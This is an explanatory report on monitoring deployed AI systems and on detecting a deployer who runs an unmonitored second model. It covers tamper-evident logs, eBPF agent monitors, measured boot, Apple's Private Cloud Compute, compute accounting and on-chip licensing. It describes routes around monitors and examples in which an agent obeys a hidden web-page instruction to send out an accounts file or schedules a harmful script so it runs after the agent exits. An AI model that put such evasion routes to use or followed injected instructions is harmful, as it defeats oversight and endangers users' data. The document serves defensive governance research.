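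hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

For the first entry, h₀ is a fixed starting value. A log with three entries might look like this.

| Entry | Contents | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:01, request 71, G allowed the answer | 3fa1… |
| 2 | 09:00:02, request 72, G blocked the answer | 8c07… |
| 3 | 09:00:03, request 73, G allowed the answer | e52d… |

Suppose the company later changes "blocked" to "allowed" in entry 2. That entry's hash becomes, say, b940…, which changes the hash of entry 3 to 17d6…. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries would also change the final hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues rejected hash chains for training data because software often reads the data in random order, and each order gives a different result. In a log, this sensitivity to order is useful because it reveals when entries have been rearranged.

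The chain provides no protection if the company holds the only copy. The company can recalculate every hash after the altered entry in moments and present a consistent log. An auditor who received e52d… at the time would notice that the new log ends in 17d6…. The company therefore has to give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a public register that many people copy. The register also prevents the company from showing one log to a regulator and another to its customers.

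The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last lodged a hash. If it lodges one once a day, up to a million entries are at risk. Lodging one every minute reduces that to about 700. An auditor checking one early entry has to recalculate the chain from there to the end, so large logs often use Merkle trees, which need only a few hashes per check.

Neither structure ensures that an entry was true when the company wrote it. If f writes the log itself, inside the TEE and after G returns its verdict, the entries are as reliable as f. The machine's owner might still shut f down, restore an old copy of the log and restart from there. To prevent this, f should fetch the latest lodged hash whenever it starts and stop if the log on disk doesn't match it.

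The signed report can also serve as a receipt. If it includes the entry's number and chain hash, the customer who sent request 72 can prove that entry 2 existed, even if the company deletes it before lodging the next hash. A customer whose request went to an unmonitored system would get no receipt, but would notice only if their software expected one with every answer.

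## What can an operating system enforce?

An operating system can keep a monitor running beside an AI system, stop the AI from interfering with it, and send all network traffic through a gateway that records it. In published tests, programs that watch AI agents at this level slowed them by no more than 8%. But an administrator, who usually works for the deployer, can change the operating system's rules. Secure boot and measured boot tie the rules to hardware evidence, so a remote verifier can tell when someone has changed them. Apple runs a large AI service on this principle, although its aim was to protect privacy.

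### Rules that the kernel applies

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls the machine's memory, disks and network. A program that needs to open a file, start another program or send data has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. The kernel can refuse the request or record it, whether or not the program cooperates.

Suppose the company from the earlier example runs M and G on a Linux server under separate accounts. An ordinary account can stop only its own programs and can't edit another account's files without permission. If M makes a tool call to stop G or delete G's records, the kernel blocks it. This works only if the AI system has its own account, but Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave their agents separate identities. An agent that uses an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, which may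 include turning off the monitor.

Other mechanisms make the separation stricter.

| Mechanism | What the kernel or network does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory access control | Applies a central policy that the owners of files and programs can't override | Mistakes in the policy |
| Sandbox | Limits a program to a short list of files and system calls | Misuse of whatever is on the list |
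| Application allowlist | Checks a program's hash or signature before starting it | Unapproved data loaded by an approved program |
| Logging gateway | Blocks every outside connection except those made by the gateway, which records them | Machines to which the rule doesn't apply |
| Append-only remote log | Sends each entry at once to another machine, which accepts additions but not changes | Entries that the server never sends |

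The gap in the allowlist matters for model substitution because a model's weights are data. The company could keep the approved server program but load the weights of the smaller model N, and an allowlist that checked only programs would not detect the change. The list therefore has to include the weights file, or the server program has to check the file's hash. Scripts cause a similar problem, since someone who can run an approved interpreter, such as Python, can often use it to run unapproved code.

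A gateway depends on its list of allowed connections. The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, Google's service for processing personal data with AI in the cloud, and examined both administrators' access and the access lists for outgoing requests. A gateway can also require each program to present a short-lived certificate. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificate proves which program is connecting but not what it will do next.

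Like a hash chain, the remote log protects old entries only if someone outside the company holds a copy. Neither helps if the server stops sending entries. To reveal this, the server could send an entry every minute, even when it has no requests. A gap would then show that logging had stopped, though the company might still blame a repair or a power cut.

### Watching AI agents from the kernel

Recent research has focused on agents, because an agent's own records can omit much of what it does. If an agent writes a script and runs it, its records may show only the command that started the script, but the kernel handles every file the script opens and every connection it makes.

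Most of the new monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Before loading one, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't corrupt memory. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record the agent's prompts and the model's answers, which it reads just before encryption or just after decryption. In a separate stream, it records which programs, files and connections the agent uses.

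AgentSight links the streams by looking for actions that an agent, or a program it started, took within 100 to 500 milliseconds of an answer. It also looks for file names or commands that appear in both streams. A second language model then reviews the combined record. In one test, a web page with a hidden instruction led a programming agent to send a file listing the computer's accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.

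This method fails when there is a delay. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a harmful script and schedules it to run every hour. The agent has exited by the time the system's scheduler starts the script, so the script is neither close in time to the model's answer nor among the programs the agent started. AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a number and attaches that number to any file the agent writes as a result. Any other program that opens the file inherits the number. In the test, the script opened a network connection within the same machine, and AgentLoupe traced the connection to the request that had caused it.

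The table shows how much longer tasks took with each monitor running. Both teams used Claude Code, but on different machines and with somewhat different tasks.

| Monitor and team | Understanding a code repository | Writing code | Compiling code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | 3.4% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
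| AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues | 4.5% | 8.0% | 7.7% |

These figures are rough, because Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, and the time an agent takes varies with the model's answers. With its tracking of files and programs turned off, AgentLoupe even appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler monitor that tracks only programs and ordinary files, not prompts. Tests over 90 rounds measured a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. An agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and then an unrelated program read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole sequence in all 30 runs of each version on each of two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that collects records from the agent's own software, could not follow the sequence once the unrelated program took over.

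The researchers wrote that sequence themselves, so the perfect score doesn't show how many real actions Agent-Warden would catch. Agent-Warden does not yet track network connections or some faster ways of reading files, and its labels disappear when the computer restarts. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe links unrelated events or misses real links.

AgentSight and AgentLoupe can record which outside service an agent contacted, but not which model the service ran. They also read prompts from the software that encrypts web traffic, so they could miss prompts sent to a model on the same computer, which might never pass through that software. An eBPF program on the invented company's servers could still record every weights file that a program opened, which would be good evidence of a second model on the same machine.

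### When the administrator is the deployer

Zheng and colleagues observe an agent at points they call "tamper-proof", a reasonable description if the agent is the only threat. Cui and colleagues state the condition more carefully, assuming that the attacker has no control over the kernel and that the component that loads the monitor is trustworthy.

A deployer who wants to escape monitoring doesn't meet that condition. The company's administrator can unload the eBPF program, add a new wrapper to the allowlist, or let M's account bypass the gateway. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for agents assumed to turn malicious eventually, lists as an advantage of eBPF that an operator can change the policy without rebuilding the kernel. This would also let a dishonest operator relax the policy in seconds and restore it before an inspection.

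The company could require two people to approve each change, which would stop a single disobedient employee but not a decision by management. Linux can also lock some rules until the next restart, so even an administrator would have to restart the server to change them. A verifier therefore needs evidence of how the machine started.

### From the firmware to the monitor

A computer starts in stages. Firmware, the software built into the machine, loads a small program called a boot loader, which loads the kernel, which starts everything else. With secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and refuses to run it if the signature is invalid. With measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next before running it, but does not block anything.

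Measured boot stores its record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or a protected function of the main processor. As with a TEE, software can't erase the record without a restart, and the hardware can sign it for remote attestation.

An integrity-checked disk extends the chain to the files. The company's software builder divides the system disk into blocks and combines their hashes in a Merkle tree. The tree's root goes into the kernel's start-up settings, and whenever a program reads a block, the kernel checks that block against the root. If the company's server used all these mechanisms, the chain would work as follows.

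| Link in the chain | What it checks | Example of a change it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start-up code | The firmware's signature | Altered firmware |
| Firmware | The boot loader's signature and hash | A boot loader that skips later checks |
| Boot loader | The signature and hash of the kernel and its settings | A kernel without the access rules |
| Kernel, reading the disk | Each block against the root of the tree | An edited policy, allowlist or copy of G |
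| Kernel, starting programs | Each program against the allowlist | An unapproved wrapper |
| Start-up program | That G and the gateway are running before M starts | A service that starts without G |
| Distant verifier | The TPM's signed record against approved values | A complete system built with different rules |

Suppose the administrator edits the access policy so that M can make outside connections. The edited block no longer matches the tree, so the kernel reports an error instead of reading it. The administrator could build a new disk with a new tree, and secure boot alone might not prevent this, because the owner of an ordinary PC can usually turn it off or add signing keys. But the new tree would change the root in the kernel's settings, the TPM would record the difference, and the verifier would reject the machine.

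As with any signed report, someone has to act on the rejection, for example by refusing to send requests or withholding the key to M's weights.

Like a TEE's launch measurement, the TPM's record won't show that an attacker later exploited a flaw in the kernel. Unlike a TEE, a TPM doesn't hide a running program's memory from the administrator, so the approved system should leave out administrator logins. The verifier still has to consider who has physical access, because on many computers the TPM is a separate chip, and someone who can open the case may be able to tamper with its connection to the processor.

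### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to answer requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company wanted to guarantee that nobody except the user, not even Apple's administrators, could see the data in a request. It used its own processors and a stripped-down operating system made from parts of iOS and macOS.

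A server can run only the programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. A security processor called the Secure Enclave loads the list at start-up, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. The system also blocks programs from generating new code as they run. It gives the model's files the same integrity protection as the programs, so it covers the weights, which an ordinary allowlist does not.

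Apple left out the remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in to a server and type commands, as well as debugging tools and general-purpose logging. Staff receive only a fixed set of records and measurements that reviewers have approved in advance.

The user's device enforces the last part of the design:

1. Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, offers the device a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
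2. The device checks each server's certificate and its signed measurements.
3. It compares the measurements with a public, append-only log of Apple's software releases.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it.

If Apple's staff installed an unlisted version, users' devices would send it nothing. Apple could add a new version to the log, but could not later remove the entry undetected. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it, or when the related updates for users' devices are available, whichever is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let outsiders check the log and run a release on a Mac. The company offers up to $100,000 for finding a way to run code that the measurements don't cover.

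Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat some of the hardware's protections. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. Because the load balancer receives nothing that identifies the user, an attacker who has broken into one server can't direct a chosen person's requests to it.

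In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the new servers combine Nvidia's AI chips, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only register of the hardware, and requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data if compromised. This reduces the dependence on a single chip maker, which is a weakness of most attestation. At the announcement, Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections and planned to continue over the summer.

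### Changing the aim from privacy to monitoring

Private Cloud Compute shows that a large company can run an AI service without giving its administrators the usual control over the servers. A service that had to guarantee monitoring could keep most of this design but would need to change several parts.

If the invented company adopted Apple's design, the most important change would be to require an outside body to approve each release after confirming that it included G. Apple signs its own releases, and its devices accept any release that Apple has signed and listed. The public log would reveal a version without a monitor, but it would not stop devices from using it. The outside body would also have to inspect the software before the company used it, because a delay of up to 90 days could leave that period unmonitored. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open system with similar aims that runs on Intel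 TDX and Nvidia's H100, is designed to move trust from a single company to parties that users can check independently, but it too was a response to confidentiality concerns.

Record-keeping would also have to change, because Apple's servers delete a request's data after answering it and the company must log every request. G could run inside the restricted system and send out a fixed record containing its verdict and a hash of the request and answer. If the law required the full text, the server could encrypt it so that only an auditor, and not company staff, could read it.

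Apple can rely on users' devices to reject a suspicious server because users want privacy, but a customer who wants an unmonitored answer has no reason to reject a server without G. The check would therefore have to run somewhere neither the company nor the customer controls, such as an independent keyserver.

Hiding users' identities would make it harder for the company to send 100 chosen customers to a different model, since the load balancer could not identify them. But it would also make it harder to find out who was misusing the service, unless G could recover an account's identity after detecting serious misuse.

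### Data centres and staff computers

Operating-system controls suit a data centre that serves one model. The servers do the same job all day, so the allowlist can be short and the gateway needs few exceptions. Engineers can replace a faulty server with one running a fresh copy of the approved system instead of logging in to repair it. The main threat is the organisation that runs the servers, so the verifier needs hardware evidence.

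On staff computers, the employer usually wants the monitoring, but an employee may try to avoid it. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) notes that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantized models on ordinary computers, without the monitoring that cloud services provide. Gomes also cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey covered public tools, so it doesn't show how many employees run models locally.

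The employer can hold the administrator's password, which removes much of the central weakness. STIG Viewer's *Apple macOS 14 Sonoma*, a security checklist for managed Macs, requires the strictest secure boot setting and enrolment in a system that lets the employer control the computer's settings. It also requires a password for the recovery tools, which a user might otherwise use to get round those settings. An allowlist can then block Ollama and similar programs.

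A list of permitted programs is harder to maintain on staff computers than on a server because staff use many different programs. Software developers often need interpreters and administrator rights, and either can be enough to run a model. A network gateway might record a download of several gigabytes, but once the model is on the computer, its prompts and answers create no outside traffic. The employer could look for programs that open very large files or use the graphics chip heavily, but video editing software does both. An employee who uses a personal laptop avoids all these controls.

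## What prevents a deployer from running a second, unmonitored system?

Nothing yet reliably prevents a deployer from running a second, unmonitored system. A deployer can prove what one machine is running, but this proof doesn't cover any other machine. Independent counts of requests and chips can expose a large unmonitored system, and cloud companies already keep some of the records needed. These counts can't reveal a system that handles only a few hundred requests a day, because it uses too little computing power. Chips that stop working unless their use is accounted for would cover more cases, but they are still only a proposal.

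### Machines that never report

In the earlier example, the invented company sends 900,000 of its daily requests to M and G and the other 100,000 to a second server. The verifier can't ask for that server's reports without knowing it exists.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to account for everything that known data centres do and also establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The paper covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months, which are hard to hide. A second system for answering requests can be much smaller. Asad and Grunseid's eight-chip server could write nearly a million answers a day, close to the invented company's whole traffic, so it could answer 100 sensitive requests in about nine seconds.

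Instead of running a second machine, the company could forward requests to another firm's model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing. An inspector who searched the company's premises would not find that model.

### Clients that refuse unattested answers

A customer's software could reject any answer that arrives without a valid report. The company would then gain nothing by sending that customer's requests to an unmonitored server. Software can apply this kind of rule at scale. According to Ansari, Google's Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a customer's next request leaves out a required signature that Google attached to the model's earlier reasoning. Here the service checks the customer's data, but the customer's software could check the service's answers in the same way.

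The rule requires a deployer that supplies reports, a list of approved measurements, and a client that treats a missing report as a failure. It suits a hospital that wants a record of every answer its staff receive. The hospital's managers can install the client on every computer, so the rule also covers employees who would rather avoid the record.

Customers who want unmonitored answers will use a different client, and the company's own staff can send requests directly to the second server.

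### Matching counts of requests

A verifier can look for requests that left no report by comparing the monitored system's log with counts from other sources. The figures below are invented.

| Source | Requests in one day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attested log | 900,000 | Requests sent to another system |
| Customers' bills | 1,000,000 | Free, internal and privately paid use |
| Network gateway | 1,030,000 | Traffic on other connections |

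The log has 100,000 fewer requests than the bills, and the company has to explain the difference. The gateway's count is higher still because customers' software resends some requests after a failure. With each response, all four large services in Ansari's survey return a record of the tokens used, so customers could supply their own totals without revealing their prompts.

An auditor will not detect a small diversion by comparing totals alone. If the auditor can estimate the 30,000 repeated requests only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 300 requests, three times the number the company wants to hide. Giving every request a unique number would solve this, because the auditor could match log entries with customers' records one by one. But the customers whose requests are missing from the log may not want to hand over their records.

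The counts also have to be independent. If the company runs the log, the billing software and the gateway, it can leave the same requests out of all three. A bank, a network carrier or the customers would be better sources.

### Reconciling 1,000 chips

A verifier can also count computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre adds up the centre's declared and verified work and compares the total with what its chips could have done. Its original purpose was to show that too little capacity remained for a secret training run.

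Suppose the company's service shares a site with its research department. The site has 1,000 chips, which provide 24,000 chip-hours a day.

| Entry | Average number of chips | Chip-hours in one day |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Attested work | 800 | 19,200 |
| Documented idle time | 100 | 2,400 |
| Unexplained | 100 | 2,400 |

The 100 unexplained chips are a reason to ask questions, but they don't prove that a hidden system exists. Some may have been restarting or under repair, and others may have run ordinary software that can't produce a report. They could also have formed 12 servers like Asad and Grunseid's, enough to produce more than 11 million answers.

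The figure of 800 is an estimate. A report might record how many tokens the chips processed, and the verifier would convert that number into chip-hours by assuming a speed. If the chips ran 10% slower than assumed, the same work occupied 889 chips and only 11 are unexplained. If they ran 10% faster, it occupied 727, and 173 are unexplained. A dishonest company would therefore try to persuade the verifier that its chips are slower than they are.

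Another error arises because chips often repeat some operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If all 800 busy chips did work of this kind, the company might declare only 533 chips' worth, and an honest site would appear to have 367 unexplained chips. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of estimating the best efficiency a cluster could achieve on a given task and the power it should draw.

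The other entries need checking too, because the company could label chips as idle while they run the second system, or leave some chips out of the inventory.

Even with perfect records, compute accounting is poor at detecting small unmonitored services. At the speed of Asad and Grunseid's server, the 100,000 diverted requests would take about 20 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the site's daily capacity. A larger model would take more, but probably still less than the measurement error. Compute accounting can limit how large an unmonitored service becomes, but counting requests is a much more sensitive way to detect a diversion of this size.

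### Cloud companies as record-keepers

If the deployer rents its chips, the cloud company has records that the deployer can't edit, including the type and number of chips, hours of use, power drawn and network traffic. These records would reveal a second group of rented chips that the deployer had not declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates such records as ready to use because cloud companies already collect them for billing and fraud detection. It also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

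A cloud company that sells access to models can keep fuller records. Google's Vertex AI logs prompts and responses for 60 days for certain advanced models, including some of Anthropic's, according to Ansari's survey of deployed systems. It does this regardless of the developer's own data retention policy, and the deployer can't turn the logging off.

Each cloud company has records only of its own customers' use. A deployer can rent from several, and machines on its own premises appear in none of their records. Ansari's hardware survey cites a calculation that someone could have presented the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 separate smaller jobs. Answering requests is even easier to split up, since each request can run on a different machine. Cloud companies would have to share their records to detect work split between them, and a cloud company that is also the deployer under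 suspicion can't serve as an independent record-keeper.

### Network taps, sensors and inspections

A verifier can attach equipment to the deployer's machines instead of relying on records. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues propose putting taps on the links between AI chips. A small computing cluster that both sides trust would then check whether the copied data match the declared work. Operators could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from the data that a cluster of AI chips ran the declared work and nothing else.

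A tap between chips would also reveal little about a model small enough to run on one chip. A tap on the building's outside connection could show how much traffic entered and where it went, even if encryption hid the contents. It would miss requests that arrived by another route or came from inside the building.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a power sensor by clamping a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recording 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the electrical patterns of three permitted activities: reading prompts, writing answers and idling. It then scored five-second stretches of the signal, each starting one second after the last, by how far they departed from those patterns. It raised an alarm if three of five consecutive scores exceeded a threshold.

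The program caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It was trained only on permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. Earlier systems trained on labelled examples detected some unfamiliar disguises less than half the time.

The recordings of permitted work are the weak point because they come from the operator's own chip. When Kimpson added 18 recorded stretches of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the program no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would not have noticed the change. Testing the program with obvious training would not have exposed the fault either, because it still detected training of that kind.

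The test used a very small model on one chip, and no operator tried to adapt to the detector. The larger limitation for coverage is that the test looked for hidden training, whereas a second model that answers questions would probably produce a pattern much like the permitted model's. The sensor might be more useful for checking the 100 chips that the company calls idle. In one of Kimpson's trials, a version of the detector that had learned only the pattern of writing answers was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time, so idling and writing answers are easy to tell apart.

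Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and look for machines without sensors. Ansari rates inspection as ready to use, but it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Infrared images and electricity records can help find large hidden sites, though neither would reveal a single server in an office.

People may be a better source of evidence about small systems. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, and regard the first as relatively ready to use. Their success depends on how many people know about the system and how loyal they are to the deployer. An unmonitored service with 100,000 requests a day probably involves engineers, sales staff and accountants, while a private route for 100 requests might involve one engineer.

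### Metering and licensing on the chip

Taps and sensors only help on machines that the verifier has found, but controls built into a chip would stay with it wherever it was moved. With workload attestation, the chip would sign a statement of what it had run, and metering would count its operations. With licensing, the chip would need regular signed permission to continue at full speed. In one "offline licensing" design that Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

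If a licensing body renewed a chip's licence only after receiving a satisfactory account of the chip's work, a hidden server that failed to report would slow down when its licence ran out. The licence would restrict the chip whichever model it ran, whereas conditional key release stops only the model whose key the developer controls.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what the system needs, including access to the chip's workload, an accurate clock, control over the chip's use and resistance to attack.

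*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the supervising processor could issue receipts for answers, to show that the deployer had used an evaluated model with particular safeguards or automatic oversight. An operator could also combine the receipts from all its chips to show that they did no other work. In the reconciliation above, each chip would count its own work, so the verifier would no longer have to guess the chip's speed. The verifier would still need to know that the company had only 1,000 chips.

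*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* described FlexHEGs as "conceptual" in June 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated them as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip controls. The designers are confident that some version is feasible but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

An alternative design would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would need up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have room for adequate protection against physical attacks. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that the H100 already has, but engineers designed those to find faults, and firmware can access them.

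Ansari cites one estimate that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. If work began in December 2026, they would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips, smuggled chips and chips from manufacturers outside the scheme would remain uncovered.

### What American chip-security law would add

The Chip Security Act, the bill in the US Congress closest to these proposals, deals with smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be either a location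 check or a "periodic" inspection, and would help show whether anyone had diverted the chips to a prohibited country. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a predictable inspection.

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. If the chip answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

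The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that chip tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

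By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the measure in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measure had not yet become law, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. That week Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software if they are its customers. The software can track the location of chips for American government audits.

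These measures show where a chip is, but not what it runs. The committee's text also covers only exported chips, so a company in Ohio could run an unmonitored system on chips that had never left the country. The most useful provision for coverage may be an optional one, under which, Rehman notes, the Commerce Department could record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. That record would give a verifier an independent count of installed chips, the first line of the reconciliation.

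### Ansari's two sets of ratings

Ansari's 2026 surveys assess twenty controls on models in use and twenty on hardware. Fifteen of the controls on models in use have a commercial foundation, and all fifteen assume a cooperative deployer. Ansari rated all twenty controls on models in use separately against several kinds of adversary, and the table shows how many were adequate against two of those kinds.

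| Adversary's resources | Dishonest user | Dishonest deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

A state can run models on its own machines, where nobody else's filters, logs or account limits apply. Ansari rated three controls as partial against this: attestation, signed tool calls and request rate limits. Ansari defends rate limits by arguing that a deployer must still use a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems doubtful for a state with its own data centres.

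The hardware survey asks how soon each control could be ready.

| Ansari's rating | Hardware controls relevant to coverage |
|---|---|
| Ready to use | Cloud records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | Identity checks on customers who rent chips, registers of chips, location checks by software |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, attestation strong enough for regulators |
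| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties |

The controls an international treaty would need most are among the least developed. The controls already available mainly count chips or restrict who can buy and rent them.

All these ratings are one author's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the twenty controls on models in use, agreed with five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less than large ones and 0.53 when all counted equally. With only seven cases, neither figure is precise. The second rater did not check the ratings of how well the controls work against adversaries.

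Some ratings may also be out of date. Ansari's September survey placed zero-knowledge proofs in the research stage because they require so much computation for large models, but FlashProve and Sable appeared two months later. The April survey treated the lack of protection across several AI chips as a drawback of attestation, but Nvidia's Blackwell servers now provide that protection. Neither advance helps detect a machine that sends no reports.

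### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights and so cannot control who runs it. Gomes notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, hosted more than two million by 2025. The hypothetical company could download one in an afternoon and use it as the second system.

The deployer can also remove the safety training. Gomes cites work by Qi and colleagues, who undermined a model's refusals by retraining it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. That experiment used OpenAI's paid retraining service, so the weakness isn't unique to open models. But a company that sells retraining can inspect the examples and refuse the job, whereas nobody can refuse a deployer who has the weights.

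A deployer that uses an open model gives up whatever capability separates it from the best closed models. The evidence in these surveys suggests that this gap is fairly small but does not measure it. DeepSeek claimed in January 2025 that its open R1 model rivalled leading closed systems. Ansari cites a finding that Chinese models became competitive within months of leading American releases, though this compares countries rather than open and closed models. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures that Gomes quotes from Stanford's AI Index.

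An open model used to evade a monitor only has to be good enough for the requests the deployer wants to hide, even if it is weaker than the best closed model. Customers who need M's most advanced abilities might notice a weaker substitute, but someone who wants an unrecorded answer to a simpler question may not care.

Gomes argues that restricting open models would make the problem worse unless people had a supervised alternative. Without one, users would move to unofficial services, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and regulators would know less about what they were doing. Gomes cites an American smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more people where they could be audited, though not those specifically trying to avoid an audit.

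Gomes would instead leave the models open and put controls in the hardware, including limits on how much computing power unattested workloads can use. Those limits could restrain a large service but would do little about a small model on an ordinary computer, which has no such controls and may never connect to a network.

### Privacy, power and cost

Closing the gap in coverage requires monitoring more people and machines. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting, and notes that it is unsettled whether privacy laws would allow it. One reply is that a verifier can check coverage using counts, hashes and chip-hours, without reading the requests. This is much less intrusive, but a record of who used an AI system and when can still be sensitive. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend confidential methods of analysis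 and strict limits on what taps and sensors can collect.

One risk of licensing is that whoever controls the licences can disable other people's chips. A few countries, above all the United States, dominate the design and supply of advanced chips, and other countries may refuse to depend on their permission. Corrupt officials could also use a chip register against opponents, and large AI companies could shape the rules to exclude competitors.

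Proposed safeguards would require several parties, or a majority of a group of governments, to approve any order to disable chips. Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement. A less threatening system would measure chips' use but could not disable them. Regulators would then have to enforce the rules through fines and courts, which is slower and works badly across borders.

Honest deployers would bear much of the burden. They would have to install sensors, replace older chips, admit inspectors and explain gaps caused by repairs or bad estimates. Large companies could manage this more easily than universities or new firms. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose confining verification to sites with thousands of chips. That would spare most small organisations but also exempt the single server that can answer nearly a million requests a day. Extending the rules to such machines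 would subject many ordinary businesses and laboratories to inspection, and the objections about privacy and cost are strongest in their case.
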